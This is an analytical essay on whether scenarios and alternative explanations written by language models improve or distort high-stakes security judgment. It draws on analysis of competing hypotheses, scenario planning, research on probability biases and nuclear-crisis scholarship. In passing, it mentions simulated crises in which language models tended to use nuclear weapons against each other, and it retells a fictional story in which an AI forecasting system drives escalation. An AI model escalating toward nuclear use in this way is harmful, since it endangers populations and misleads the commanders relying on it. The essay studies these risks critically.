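# Whether AI-Generated Scenarios Improve or Degrade High-Stakes Policy Judgment

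## What scenarios, competing hypotheses and red teams are for

Officials and commanders often have to act before they know what is going on. Intelligence services and planning staffs give them alternatives to the views they already hold. An alternative may be a rival explanation of the evidence, an objection to the plan, another course of action with its steps and resources worked out, or a scenario, which describes how events could unfold but is not a forecast. For decades people wrote all of this material. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now write some of it, and researchers have begun to ask whether it improves or worsens readers' judgment.

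Suppose a defence minister learns that a neighbouring state has moved forty thousand troops close to the border. The neighbour calls the movement an exercise, but it may be preparation for an attack. The minister can send a brigade to the border, which costs money and could provoke the attack it is meant to deter, or wait and risk losing the first days of a war.

### Why such judgments are hard to improve

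A weather forecaster finds out every evening whether the morning's forecast was right. The minister's analysts may see one or two build-ups of this size in a career, so past frequencies are a poor guide and the analysts never see enough cases to learn from. Feedback comes late or not at all. If the brigade deploys and the troops then leave, nobody can tell whether the brigade deterred an attack or the troops were only there for an exercise. Some of the feedback that does arrive is less useful because people misremember what they predicted. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), a manual for staffs who want to challenge their own plans, warns of hindsight bias, in which people convince themselves after an event that they had predicted it.

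The neighbour also has every reason to mislead, and would announce an exercise even if it were planning to attack. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* lists incomplete information and the limits of the human mind among the lasting problems of intelligence, and adds that adversaries may conceal their intentions and capabilities.

Analysts are also accountable for what they write, and ministers for what follows. That can make people careful, but it can also push them towards the view that is easiest to defend or that their superiors already hold. The UK Ministry of Defence cites the Chilcot Inquiry, Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, which criticised the "misleading and unjustified certainty" of statements about Iraq's weapons. The ministry argues that red teaming could have produced a sounder analysis, which is possible but can't be tested.

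### Analysis of competing hypotheses

A structured analytic technique is a fixed procedure that intelligence analysts follow to make their reasoning explicit and less biased. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, consider analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) perhaps the best known. Its inventor, the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, wrote articles on the psychology of judgment for the agency's internal use between 1978 and 1986 and later collected them in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

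Heuer gives the reasons for the method in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer they already suspect, check whether the information supports it, and stop if it does. But most of the evidence for a favourite explanation usually fits its rivals as well. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but can infer little about which illness it is. Evidence is "diagnostic" only if it changes the relative likelihood of the hypotheses. Heuer also thought that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and an analyst who never lists the correct one cannot choose it. The method puts the comparison on paper because, in Heuer's view, most people cannot hold several hypotheses in mind while comparing each with every piece of evidence.

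The analysts start by listing hypotheses, preferably in a group with mixed backgrounds, and they judge none of them until the list is complete. Next they list the evidence, including their own assumptions and things they would expect to see but do not. They enter both in a matrix and work across it row by row, asking whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. For the troop movement, a small matrix might look like this:

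| Evidence | Exercise | Attack | Show of force to win concessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour announced an exercise, with an end date | consistent | consistent | consistent |
| Field hospitals with blood supplies have moved forward | inconsistent | consistent | consistent |
| Commanders have cancelled leave for weeks past the end date | inconsistent | consistent | consistent |
| Analysts see no call-up of reservists | consistent | inconsistent | consistent |
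| **Inconsistent items** | **2** | **1** | **0** |

The announcement fits all three hypotheses, so it has no diagnostic value and the analysts delete it. They also reconsider the wording of the hypotheses. Then they read down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. They favour the one with the least evidence against it, which here is the show of force. If they had listed only "exercise" and "attack", the same evidence would have favoured attack.

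An analysis can therefore fail on coverage, the share of cases in which the list includes the correct explanation or a workable option, or on selection, which is giving the listed items the right weight. The show-of-force explanation ranks first here partly because a convincing bluff could include almost anything, so a sceptical colleague would ask for a more precise wording.

The sixth step is to ask how the conclusion would change if a critical item of evidence were wrong. The only evidence against an attack is that nobody has seen a call-up. Heuer would have the analyst ask whether one could realistically expect to see a call-up if the neighbour were planning to attack. If the neighbour could call up reservists quietly, the lack of a sighting no longer counts against an attack, and an attack fits the evidence as well as a show of force does. Heuer made the same point about India's nuclear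 tests of 1998. US intelligence had reported no indication of a test in the near term, and Heuer argued that ACH would have put "India is preparing a test and hiding it" on the list of hypotheses. The last two steps are to report the likelihood of every hypothesis, including the weak ones, and to name future events that would change the assessment.

Some versions weight the evidence. The US Army's *Red Team Handbook* scores an inconsistent item as −1 and multiplies that by ratings from 0 to 2 for the evidence's credibility and relevance. In its worked example, about who bombed a checkpoint, two of the five suspects tie at −1 before weighting. After weighting, one scores −4 and the other −2, because the evidence against the first comes from a more credible source.

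Heuer regarded the count as only a rough ranking and insisted that the analyst, not the matrix, makes the decision. He also expected users to become less sure of what they thought they knew. Experiments have provided little evidence that they also become more accurate.

### Scenario planning

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is mostly for working out what is happening now. Scenario planning covers a longer period and is meant to challenge the assumption that the future will resemble the present. NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, recommends that defence leaders use scenarios to get beyond that "default" picture.

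The common form of scenario exercise uses two uncertainties. In an early example from 1968, Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, drew a matrix for its French business. According to Berrett-Koehler's *Methods for Building Scenarios*, one axis was the availability of natural gas and the other was whether France would liberalise its oil regime. The UK Ministry of Defence teaches much the same procedure as "alternative futures analysis". A group defines the question, lists the factors that could affect it and votes for the two most critical. *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015), from the risk-intelligence firm RANE, gives two criteria for such a vote, which are how much the factor matters to the question and how uncertain it is. The group then names the two extremes of each factor, combines them into four futures, and describes how each could develop from the present.

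Suppose the minister plans to keep a brigade at the border for sixty days. The staff settle on two uncertainties: whether the allies stay united, and whether the neighbour can afford to keep its troops mobilised.

| | The neighbour can afford a long mobilisation | The neighbour cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies stay united** | A standoff lasts many months. The brigade goes home before the troops do. | The neighbour must soon withdraw or strike. The brigade may deter it, if it arrives early. |
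| **Allies split** | The neighbour waits while the alliance frays. The brigade stands alone, then leaves. | The neighbour is short of time and faces a weak opponent. The brigade may come too late. |

The sixty-day limit fails in both futures on the left, and on the right the outcome depends on speed. So the staff might propose a faster deployment and a second brigade to relieve the first, without deciding which future is coming. The UK government calls this policy stress-testing. Its science office published five scenarios for AI in 2030 for this purpose in July 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The descriptions of the futures also provide signposts. For instance, a public quarrel among the allies over sanctions would suggest that events are moving towards the bottom row.

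The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a "cone of plausibility" when planners have a fair idea of what will drive events. The planners write the most likely course first, then change some of its assumptions to get a good case, a bad case and a "wildcard" built on an unlikely shock.

### Red-team methods

A red team is a group of people or a system assigned to attack a plan or judgment, or to argue an adversary's side.

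Devil's advocacy is the simplest method: once the staff have a plan, somebody argues that it will fail and gives the reasons. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests it as a remedy for overconfidence, and prefers an advocate who had little part in writing the plan. In the brigade's case, the advocate might argue that the only rail line to the border crosses a bridge within range of the neighbour's artillery. The ministry also warns that a challenge nobody takes seriously can do harm, because it makes people more confident in a plan that hasn't been properly tested.

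The premortem is meant to get people to voice doubts about a plan. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, observed that people who know a project's weaknesses are often reluctant to mention them during planning. In a premortem, the leader briefs the team and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, and then they take turns reading out one reason each until all have been listed. The project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. Klein describes a session on software for military air-campaign planners. A team member who had been silent until then pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein cites research from 1989 in which imagining that an event had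 already happened improved people's ability to identify reasons for outcomes by 30%. Collins, in *The premortem*, notes that this is the article's only citation and calls the academic literature thin.

In the third method, a group that the British call a red cell plays the adversary. This guards against "mirroring", the assumption that the other side thinks as we do. The UK Ministry of Defence illustrates the danger with Pearl Harbor. American officials concluded that Japan would not attack because they knew its leaders thought a war risky and doubted they could win a long one. But Japan's leaders expected the United States to negotiate after an initial attack.

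The ministry wants a red cell to consist of experts on the adversary who work apart from the home staff and do not know the staff's intentions. They describe the adversary's conditions, beliefs, motives and values, and mark which of these encourage an action and which discourage it. A red cell that plays the neighbour's general staff might report that, from across the border, the minister's brigade looks like the first wave of an invasion.

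### What changes when a language model writes the alternatives

An analyst can give a language model any of these tasks in ordinary prose. The analyst might describe the troop movement and ask for, say, ten mutually exclusive explanations, each with the evidence one should expect to see if it were true. The analyst might also give the model the brigade plan and ask why it failed, or tell the model to answer as the neighbour's general staff. The model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from probabilities it learned from a vast body of text. The draw is usually partly random, so the same request can produce a different list the next time. The instructions can also contain a whole procedure. skills.cat's *Futurist analyst*, a set of written directions for an AI agent, tells it to pick the two or three factors that are most uncertain and would have the most impact,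 and to build two to four scenarios from them, a procedure that resembles the one Shell's planners used.

Language models can generate scenarios and explanations with much less time and labour than people need. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the British civil service's guide to these methods, allows several weeks and ten to twenty participants for building new scenarios and testing a policy in them. Picavet, Maroni and colleagues also call foresight resource-intensive in *Human Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, which reports on an Australian state government that tried using language models to generate scenarios. A model can list ten explanations in seconds or minutes and add an eleventh with almost no extra effort, whereas a room of analysts runs out of time or ideas.

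Reading and checking the list still takes as long as before. The Government Office for Science holds that futures work has its effect when decision makers take part in it, rather than when they receive a final report. A finished set of scenarios from a model is much closer to the final report, so some of that effect may be lost.

### Forecasting, foresight and what studies measure

A forecast gives the probability of an event, such as a 30% chance that the neighbour attacks within thirty days. Foresight describes what could happen. The four futures above have no probabilities attached, and if one of them comes about, the other three were not mistakes. Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in a study of AI in Europe up to 2045, which aimed to map several plausible paths rather than predict one. The Government Office for Science contrasts foresight with models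 that project past trends forward, which become less reliable as the system changes. That objection applies less to an analyst who judges the odds of an attack next month. ACH falls somewhere between forecasting and foresight, since the analyst lists a range of explanations and then ranks them.

The distinction matters because researchers can score a forecast. The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over forecasts. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives a probability of 0.9 to an attack that never comes scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, while a colleague who gives 0.6 scores 0.36. If the attack had come, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. The bolder analyst therefore does 0.15 better than the colleague if the attack comes and 0.45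 worse if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that an analyst gives a 70% chance should occur. Establishing this takes many forecasts, which is difficult when the events are rare, and good calibration does not guarantee useful warning. If one build-up in twenty ends in an attack, an analyst who says 5% every time is perfectly calibrated but never singles out the dangerous one. Coherence means that the probabilities follow the rules of probability, though coherent probabilities can still be wrong. If exactly one of the three explanations in the matrix must be true, an analyst who gives them 50%, 40% and 30% breaks those rules, because the total is 120%.

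Another measure is confidence, or how sure people say they are, which can rise while accuracy stays the same. The range of options measures how many alternatives they consider and how much these differ. User satisfaction measures whether they found the help useful or would want it again.

Range and satisfaction are much easier to measure than accuracy, especially in real policy work, where the Government Office for Science acknowledges that benefits are hard to prove afterwards. But neither is a substitute for accuracy. The minister's staff might receive twenty explanations of the troop movement and find them stimulating, but the true one could still be missing, or they could overlook it.

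## Why an added alternative can help or mislead: the theory

### Coverage and selection

If a language model adds explanations to an analyst's existing list, coverage can rise but not fall. The analyst then has more explanations to weigh, which can make selection better or worse.

Take a hundred cases like the troop movement. The true explanation is on the analyst's list in 80 of them, and the analyst picks it in 60% of those 80:

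accuracy = coverage × selection = 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

If the model's additions raise coverage to 90% and selection stays at 60%, the analyst is right in 54% of cases. If the longer list is confusing and selection falls to 50%, accuracy drops to 45%, below the 48% the analyst would have reached without help. The analyst therefore gains only if selection stays above 53.3% (0.48 ÷ 0.90).

This calculation assumes that the analyst never picks the right answer when it is missing from the list. Real analysts can add "something else" to the list, reserve some probability for it, or revise the list when new evidence arrives. These options reduce both the harm from a gap in the list and the benefit of the model's additions. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, although a minister loses far more by missing an attack than by misreading a military exercise.

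The lower the original list's coverage, the further selection can fall before adding alternatives does harm. An analyst whose list includes the right answer 40% of the time (coverage), and who picks it in 60% of those cases (selection), is right 24% of the time. If a model raises coverage to 60%, selection can fall to 40% before the analyst is right less often than before. But for an expert who starts with 95% coverage and the same 60% selection, even a perfect list would do harm if selection fell below 57%, so the expert has very little to gain.

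The newly covered cases are probably also hard, since people tend to leave out explanations they find implausible. If the analyst picks the truth in only two of the ten new cases, the number of correct answers rises from 48 to 50. If the extra entries also cause the analyst to miss the truth in three of the 48 cases previously answered correctly, the total falls to 47.

### How an added alternative helps

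In search and rescue, omitting or neglecting a hypothesis can delay finding the lost person. Planners divide a mapped search area into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each. They also reserve some probability for "the rest of the world". According to *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012), long delays in finding someone most often occur because the person had left the search area and the planners were slow to extend it. Hill compares this with "scenario lock" in US Coast Guard searches, where planners fixate on one scenario and exclude the others.

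These planners do have a "something else" entry, but it helps little if they give it too low a probability. Suppose searchers cover the whole area, with a 70% chance of finding anyone who is there, and find nobody. Planners who began with 20% on the rest of the world should now put it at 45%. Planners who began with 5% should put it at only 15%, and would probably search the same woods again. A list of specific ways out of the area could have led them to start with a higher figure.

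An alternative can help even if it is false. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) traced several biases to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They reasoned that prompting people to consider the opposite should reduce bias in how they take in new evidence on social issues and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. For example, an analyst who is sure that a neighbouring country is only holding a military exercise may overlook the field hospitals it has set up. If a colleague's or a model's scenario describes an attack, the analyst has a reason to look at the hospitals again, and the analyst's selection of evidence may improve whether or not an attack is coming.

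The same remedy works against anchoring, the influence of a first number or account on later judgment. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer argued that anchoring occurs because a number makes people think of what they know that fits it. An analyst who first reads "70% chance of attack" will think of the field hospitals before remembering that no reservists have been called up. When the researchers had experts in a real-world setting list arguments against an anchor, the anchor affected them less.

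An AI model can supply such counterarguments, but it can also supply the anchor if the analyst reads its estimate or account of events first. The experts in that study listed the arguments themselves. Reading an AI-written list takes less thought and may help less.

### How imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll attributed this to the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily. Students who also had to explain the victory were no more affected than those who only imagined it.

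The effect was less consistent in Carroll's second experiment, in which 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports a related result: mock jurors in a murder case took a claim of a coincidental DNA match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match.

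A scenario makes an event easy to imagine. If the minister reads a model's vivid account of tanks crossing the border, an attack may seem more likely even though nobody has learned anything new about the neighbour. The higher estimate could still be more accurate if the minister had been underestimating the danger. Carroll's experiments show which way the estimate is likely to move, but not whether it becomes more accurate.

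### Detailed stories and the conjunction fallacy

Each detail a writer adds to a scenario lowers its probability or, at best, leaves it unchanged, because more things have to be true at once. Yet the detail often makes the scenario more convincing. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension in that year. The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, even though two events together cannot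 be more likely than one of them alone. The psychologists suggested that people naturally ask how likely the suspension would be if there were an invasion, and that the answer, a fairly high number, acts as an anchor for their estimate.

The two estimates came from different people, so the difference between them may not reflect an error. A forecaster who reads about Poland learns of a route to the suspension that the other group may never have considered, and could sensibly give a higher probability to the suspension, with or without an invasion. If so, the scenario exposed an omission, and the group that hadn't seen it gave too low a figure. But this doesn't explain the cases in which the same people saw both statements. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man chosen at random for a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than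 to have had a heart attack.

In other problems they found that mentioning a cause or motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act if the cause or motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and is not obvious. A language model can easily produce such motives. "The neighbour will attack to distract its public from a banking crisis" may sound more likely than "the neighbour will attack", even though it covers only some of the ways an attack could happen.

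Plans have the same weakness. Imagine a scenario in which the brigade succeeds in five steps. The rail line stays open, the troops arrive on time, the neighbour notices them, its leaders see that the move is defensive, and they withdraw. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Each step looks safe, but the whole sequence will happen as described only one time in three. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who use scenarios to judge probabilities rate an outcome like this, which needs a series of likely steps, as more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. A careful plan can usually fail in many ways, each of them unlikely. If five independent faults each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 41%.

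They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, establishing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on probabilities, but highly misleading as the main way to estimate a probability.

### How the list changes the odds

A plain list can have a similar effect without any story. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of "support", meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of an attack is then

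P(attack) = support for attack ÷ (support for attack + support for no attack)

If the support is 2 for an attack and 8 for no attack, the judged probability of an attack is 20%. Suppose a model then lists three routes to an attack: a clash at a checkpoint, a collapse of talks and a coup. Each reminds the reader of something, which raises the support for an attack to, say, 3.5 and the judged probability to about 30%. If the model had instead listed innocent reasons for the troop movement and raised the support for no attack to 12, the probability would have fallen to about 14%. Researchers call such listing "unpacking".

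Hill tested this on 32 men with experience of planning searches, using a fictional lost deer hunter. Half of them considered five ways the hunter could have left the search area, and their average estimate of the probability that he had left rose from 19% to 22%. The other half considered five segments inside the area, and their average estimate fell from 16% to 14%. Only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the hypothesis they had unpacked, but the more experienced planners did not seem less prone to the effect. Planners often neglect the possibility that the person is outside the search area, so the rise to 22% may have been a correction.

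Unpacking an event into examples can also lower its judged probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples made no difference, but listing atypical ones made the whole event seem less likely. They concluded that support theory as it stood could not explain these results. If a model lists far-fetched routes to war, the reader may therefore judge war less likely.

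The way a list divides the possibilities also matters. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's estimates lean towards equal probabilities for all the items on a list, however it is divided. They call this bias partition dependence, and they think people typically start by giving every item the same probability and then adjust too little. In their five studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew the subject better, but even top experts in decision analysis were prone to it.

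*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, a later work on reducing the bias, models an estimate as a mixture of a person's support for the event and a prior belief. Suppose that an analyst's evidence alone would justify a 10% probability of attack, and that the analyst gives this figure a weight of 70% and the equal split a weight of 30%. (The weights are only for illustration.)

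| Items on the list | Attack's share under an equal split | Judged probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack; no attack | 1/2 | 22% |
| Attack; five peaceful explanations | 1/6 | 12% |
| Five kinds of attack; no attack | 5/6 | 32% |

The evidence is the same in every row. An official who asks a model "How could this turn into a war?" will get a list like the one in the bottom row, while one who asks "What else could explain these movements?" will get one closer to the middle row. So the wording of the request can affect the estimate before anybody has discussed the evidence.

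### Why ten scenarios from one model are not ten opinions

The average of ten people's estimates is usually better than a typical single estimate, because some people guess too high and others too low, so part of the error cancels out. This works only to the extent that they make different errors. If they have all read the same mistaken report, their average will contain the same mistake.

Suppose that n sources each estimate the probability of an attack, that their errors have the same variance, and that the errors of any two sources have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is then the variance of one source multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. With m independent sources, it would be the variance of one source divided by m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the n correlated ones are worth:

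m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten sources with r = 0.6 are equivalent to 10 ÷ 6.4, or about 1.6, independent sources. A hundred are equivalent to about 1.66, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67. If r were 0.1, ten sources would be equivalent to about 5.3 independent ones.

Ten answers from one language model differ partly because the model draws its words at random. Averaging them removes some of that variation, but not the errors that come from the model's training or the official's request, which all ten answers share. The 0.6 figure is an assumption here, though researchers have measured how similar models' outputs are.

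The formula applies to numerical estimates, but lists of explanations have a comparable problem. If two analysts each miss the true explanation in 20% of cases, and their omissions are independent, both will miss it in only 4%. Two lists from one model could both miss it in nearly 20%, because whatever kept it off one list is likely to keep it off the other. If six of a model's ten scenarios end in war, a reader can easily mistake this for a six-to-four vote among ten people, when it is closer to the repeated opinions of one or two.

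### Synthetic foresight in a nuclear crisis

The strategic studies scholar James Johnson has applied several of these ideas to nuclear crises. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, Johnson uses "synthetic foresight" to mean AI simulations of imagined futures, paths to escalation and an adversary's intentions. Johnson argues that generative AI blurs the line between forecasting and foresight. Leaders under pressure may mistake a polished scenario for a prediction, and then for a recommendation. Johnson describes three ways this could make a crisis more dangerous.

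Extreme paths could come to seem normal. Intelligence analysts have traditionally been reluctant to predict unlikely catastrophes, since such predictions usually turn out wrong and damage the analyst's reputation, but a model can generate them without anyone taking that risk. If planners keep reading scenarios in which China responds to American naval activity near Taiwan with nuclear weapons, Johnson expects the idea to enter plans and doctrine. Johnson adds that models learn from writing about war that focuses on escalation, because crises that ended quietly are harder to document. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* mentions simulated crises in which language models tended to use nuclear weapons against each other, but finds that these simulations provide little evidence about escalation in the real world.

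One existing experiment comes fairly close to testing the psychological part of this claim. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had thirty students imagine encounters with people they knew, either once or four times on the day of the test, and rate how plausible each encounter was from 1 to 5. Unpleasant encounters averaged 2.27 when imagined once and 2.77 when imagined four times. Pleasant ones rose from 2.47 to 2.81, but neutral ones showed no reliable change. The students initially rated emotional encounters as less plausible than neutral ones, and repetition closed that gap.

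These students imagined events in their own lives and rated plausibility, not probability, so the result may not carry over to nuclear war, even though it is an emotional subject. The results on atypical examples also suggest that a far-fetched scenario could have the opposite effect. Researchers could test this by giving officers one or ten AI-written accounts of the same nuclear escalation and then asking how likely it is. It would be much harder to find out whether such accounts change a country's doctrine, because that takes years and there is no identical country without the AI for comparison.

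Johnson also worries that AI systems will misread intent. After the American strikes on Iran in 2025, Iran retaliated against a US base in Qatar but calibrated the attack to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but Johnson thinks an AI system might have classed the attack simply as aggression. Researchers could test this conjecture fairly easily by giving models and analysts descriptions of ambiguous military moves whose purpose later became known, and comparing their readings. They would have to choose episodes that were not in the models' training data, or a model could just reproduce historians' conclusions.

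The remaining danger is feedback between rivals, in which each side treats the other's precautions as evidence of hostility. Johnson illustrates this with a story set in 2028. An American system named Starfire gives an 82% probability of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. An intelligence officer points out that the Chinese movements could be a drill or a show of force, but the admiral raises alert levels and disperses aircraft. Chinese commanders conclude that the Americans are preparing to strike, and their own system puts the probability of an American strike at 91%. China mobilises its missile brigades, and Starfire raises its estimate to 95%.

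Starfire's last step is a reasoning mistake that people can also make. Suppose the minister's staff think an attack is 20% likely and then see the neighbour mobilise its missile units. If a neighbour planning to attack would mobilise 90% of the time, and one with no such plan would mobilise 30% of the time, the probability of attack should rise to 43%. But if the minister has just sent a brigade to the border, a frightened neighbour with no plan to attack might mobilise 80% of the time. The mobilisation is then weak evidence, and the probability should rise only to 22%.

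Starfire is a fictional system from a story that Johnson developed, along with another about India and Pakistan, with the help of language models including ChatGPT, partly to see how such models portray a crisis. The stories make the argument easier to follow, but they are not evidence that real commanders would behave this way. Starfire also produces a forecast, "82% within 96 hours", along with its simulations. The admiral may be responding to that forecast, and might have treated four scenarios without probabilities quite differently.

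Wargames could test the feedback claim by giving AI systems to some rival teams and not others, but researchers would have to decide in advance which results would count against the claim. Johnson mentions a 2024 wargame about Taiwan in which leaders delayed decisions so they could examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Johnson regards this hesitation as dangerous, like a rush to act, because commanders need speed. If both haste and delay confirm the argument, no wargame can refute it. Johnson accepts, however, that AI could support restraint under the right institutional conditions.

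### The case that AI can aid restraint

The international relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes are more hopeful. They summarise their view in a brief for Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy recommendations submitted to the UN Secretary-General. Their central idea is "security dilemma sensibility", which leaders show when they are open to the idea that an adversary may be acting out of fear and recognise that their own actions may have helped cause it.

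Holmes and Wheeler argue that AI could strengthen this sensibility by finding patterns in historical and current data that human analysts overlook. They also see AI's lack of emotion as an advantage. According to Scimex's press summary of their work, *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, an unemotional perspective can help decipher an adversary's motives. A frightened minister may struggle to imagine that the neighbour is also frightened. A model can write out the neighbour's view of the brigade on request, much as a red cell would.

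They rely on theory and on thought experiments about past crises, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have feared was cover for a real attack. Their evidence is therefore no more direct than Johnson's. They also warn that leaders who rely too heavily on AI could neglect the face-to-face contact that builds trust between adversaries, and they want human judgment to remain in charge. Erskine's report lists automation bias among the dangers of using AI in decisions about war. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice when the person could have discovered the error.

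Holmes and Wheeler's claim can be tested in much the same way as Johnson's. Researchers could run a simulated crisis in which only some teams receive an AI-written account of the adversary's fears, and record what each team believes and does. They would need to include some adversaries who are about to attack. A worried staff could easily overlook the possibility that the neighbour is afraid of them, so adding it improves coverage. But if the account is so persuasive that teams hold back whether or not an attack is coming, it has made them more restrained without making them better at telling a frightened neighbour from an aggressive one.

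## Experiments on analysis of competing hypotheses

After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, is now one of the most widely taught of these techniques. Researchers have run only a few experiments on it, most of them small. Participants who used ACH seldom judged better than those who did not, and sometimes judged worse.

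### Fifty analysts and four tribes

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the main experiment with working analysts, which took place at a British intelligence organisation. Fifty analysts, with an average of 14 months in the job, took part during their regular training. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a problem. The other half worked on the same problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

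In the problem, the analysts' government had captured a man from the fictional region of Zuma, and the analysts had to judge which of its four tribes he came from. The Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts received twelve facts about the man, for example that he was under 40 and did not practise a religion, and learned how common each trait was in each tribe. They could trust the facts because the man had taken a truth serum.

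The researchers calculated the correct probabilities with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If the twelve facts are independent of one another, there is a 46% chance that the man is Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda. The researchers published the probabilities the analysts gave in 2018, and Dhami and colleagues examined the analysts' worksheets in 2019. Both publications concern the same fifty people, so they count as one experiment.

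| | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error of a probability | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The error is the average gap between an analyst's probability and the Bayesian answer. Random numbers would have had an error of 0.33, so both groups did only slightly better than chance. The ACH group's probabilities were less coherent and less accurate, but with 25 people in each group, the differences in the top two rows could be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not show that ACH does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 0.02 in favour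 of ACH to 0.11 against it.

The ACH group was better at one thing, judging how useful each of the twelve facts was. Its ratings followed the facts' real value much more closely than the comparison group's did (an average correlation of 0.68, against 0.17). Going through the matrix row by row probably helped. But ACH users who rated the facts well gave hardly more accurate probabilities than those who rated them badly, whereas in the comparison group the analysts with better ratings also gave more accurate probabilities. The researchers had not expected this and suggest that ACH's way of combining the evidence, by counting inconsistencies, is too crude to make use of what the analysts have learned.

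### Why counting inconsistencies can mislead

Suppose the minister's staff start out 90% sure that the neighbour is holding an exercise and give an attack only 10%, because nearly all such build-ups in the past were exercises. They then learn that field hospitals have moved forward, which they would expect in 40% of exercises and 60% of attacks. To apply Bayes' rule, they multiply each starting probability by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, and divide by the total:

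P(exercise, given the hospitals) = (0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.86

The staff should still put the probability of an exercise at 86%. In an ACH matrix, however, they might mark the hospitals as consistent with an attack and inconsistent with an exercise, since most exercises don't include them. ACH would then rank the attack first, because it has no inconsistent items and the exercise has one. It would take six independent items of this strength to make an attack more likely than an exercise.

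Within ACH, the staff could enter the neighbour's long record of harmless exercises as another item, inconsistent with an attack, but this would only produce a tie. If they marked the record as doubly inconsistent, the exercise hypothesis would come out ahead. A second item as weak as the one about hospitals would then restore the tie, even though the probability of an exercise would still be 80%.

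An analyst who counts only inconsistencies also ignores evidence that supports a hypothesis. Suppose the staff think an attack and a show of force are equally likely, and find something that would occur in 90% of attacks and 50% of shows of force. They would probably mark it as consistent with both and delete it. Three independent items like this should raise the probability of an attack from 50% to 85%, but none of them would change the count of inconsistencies.

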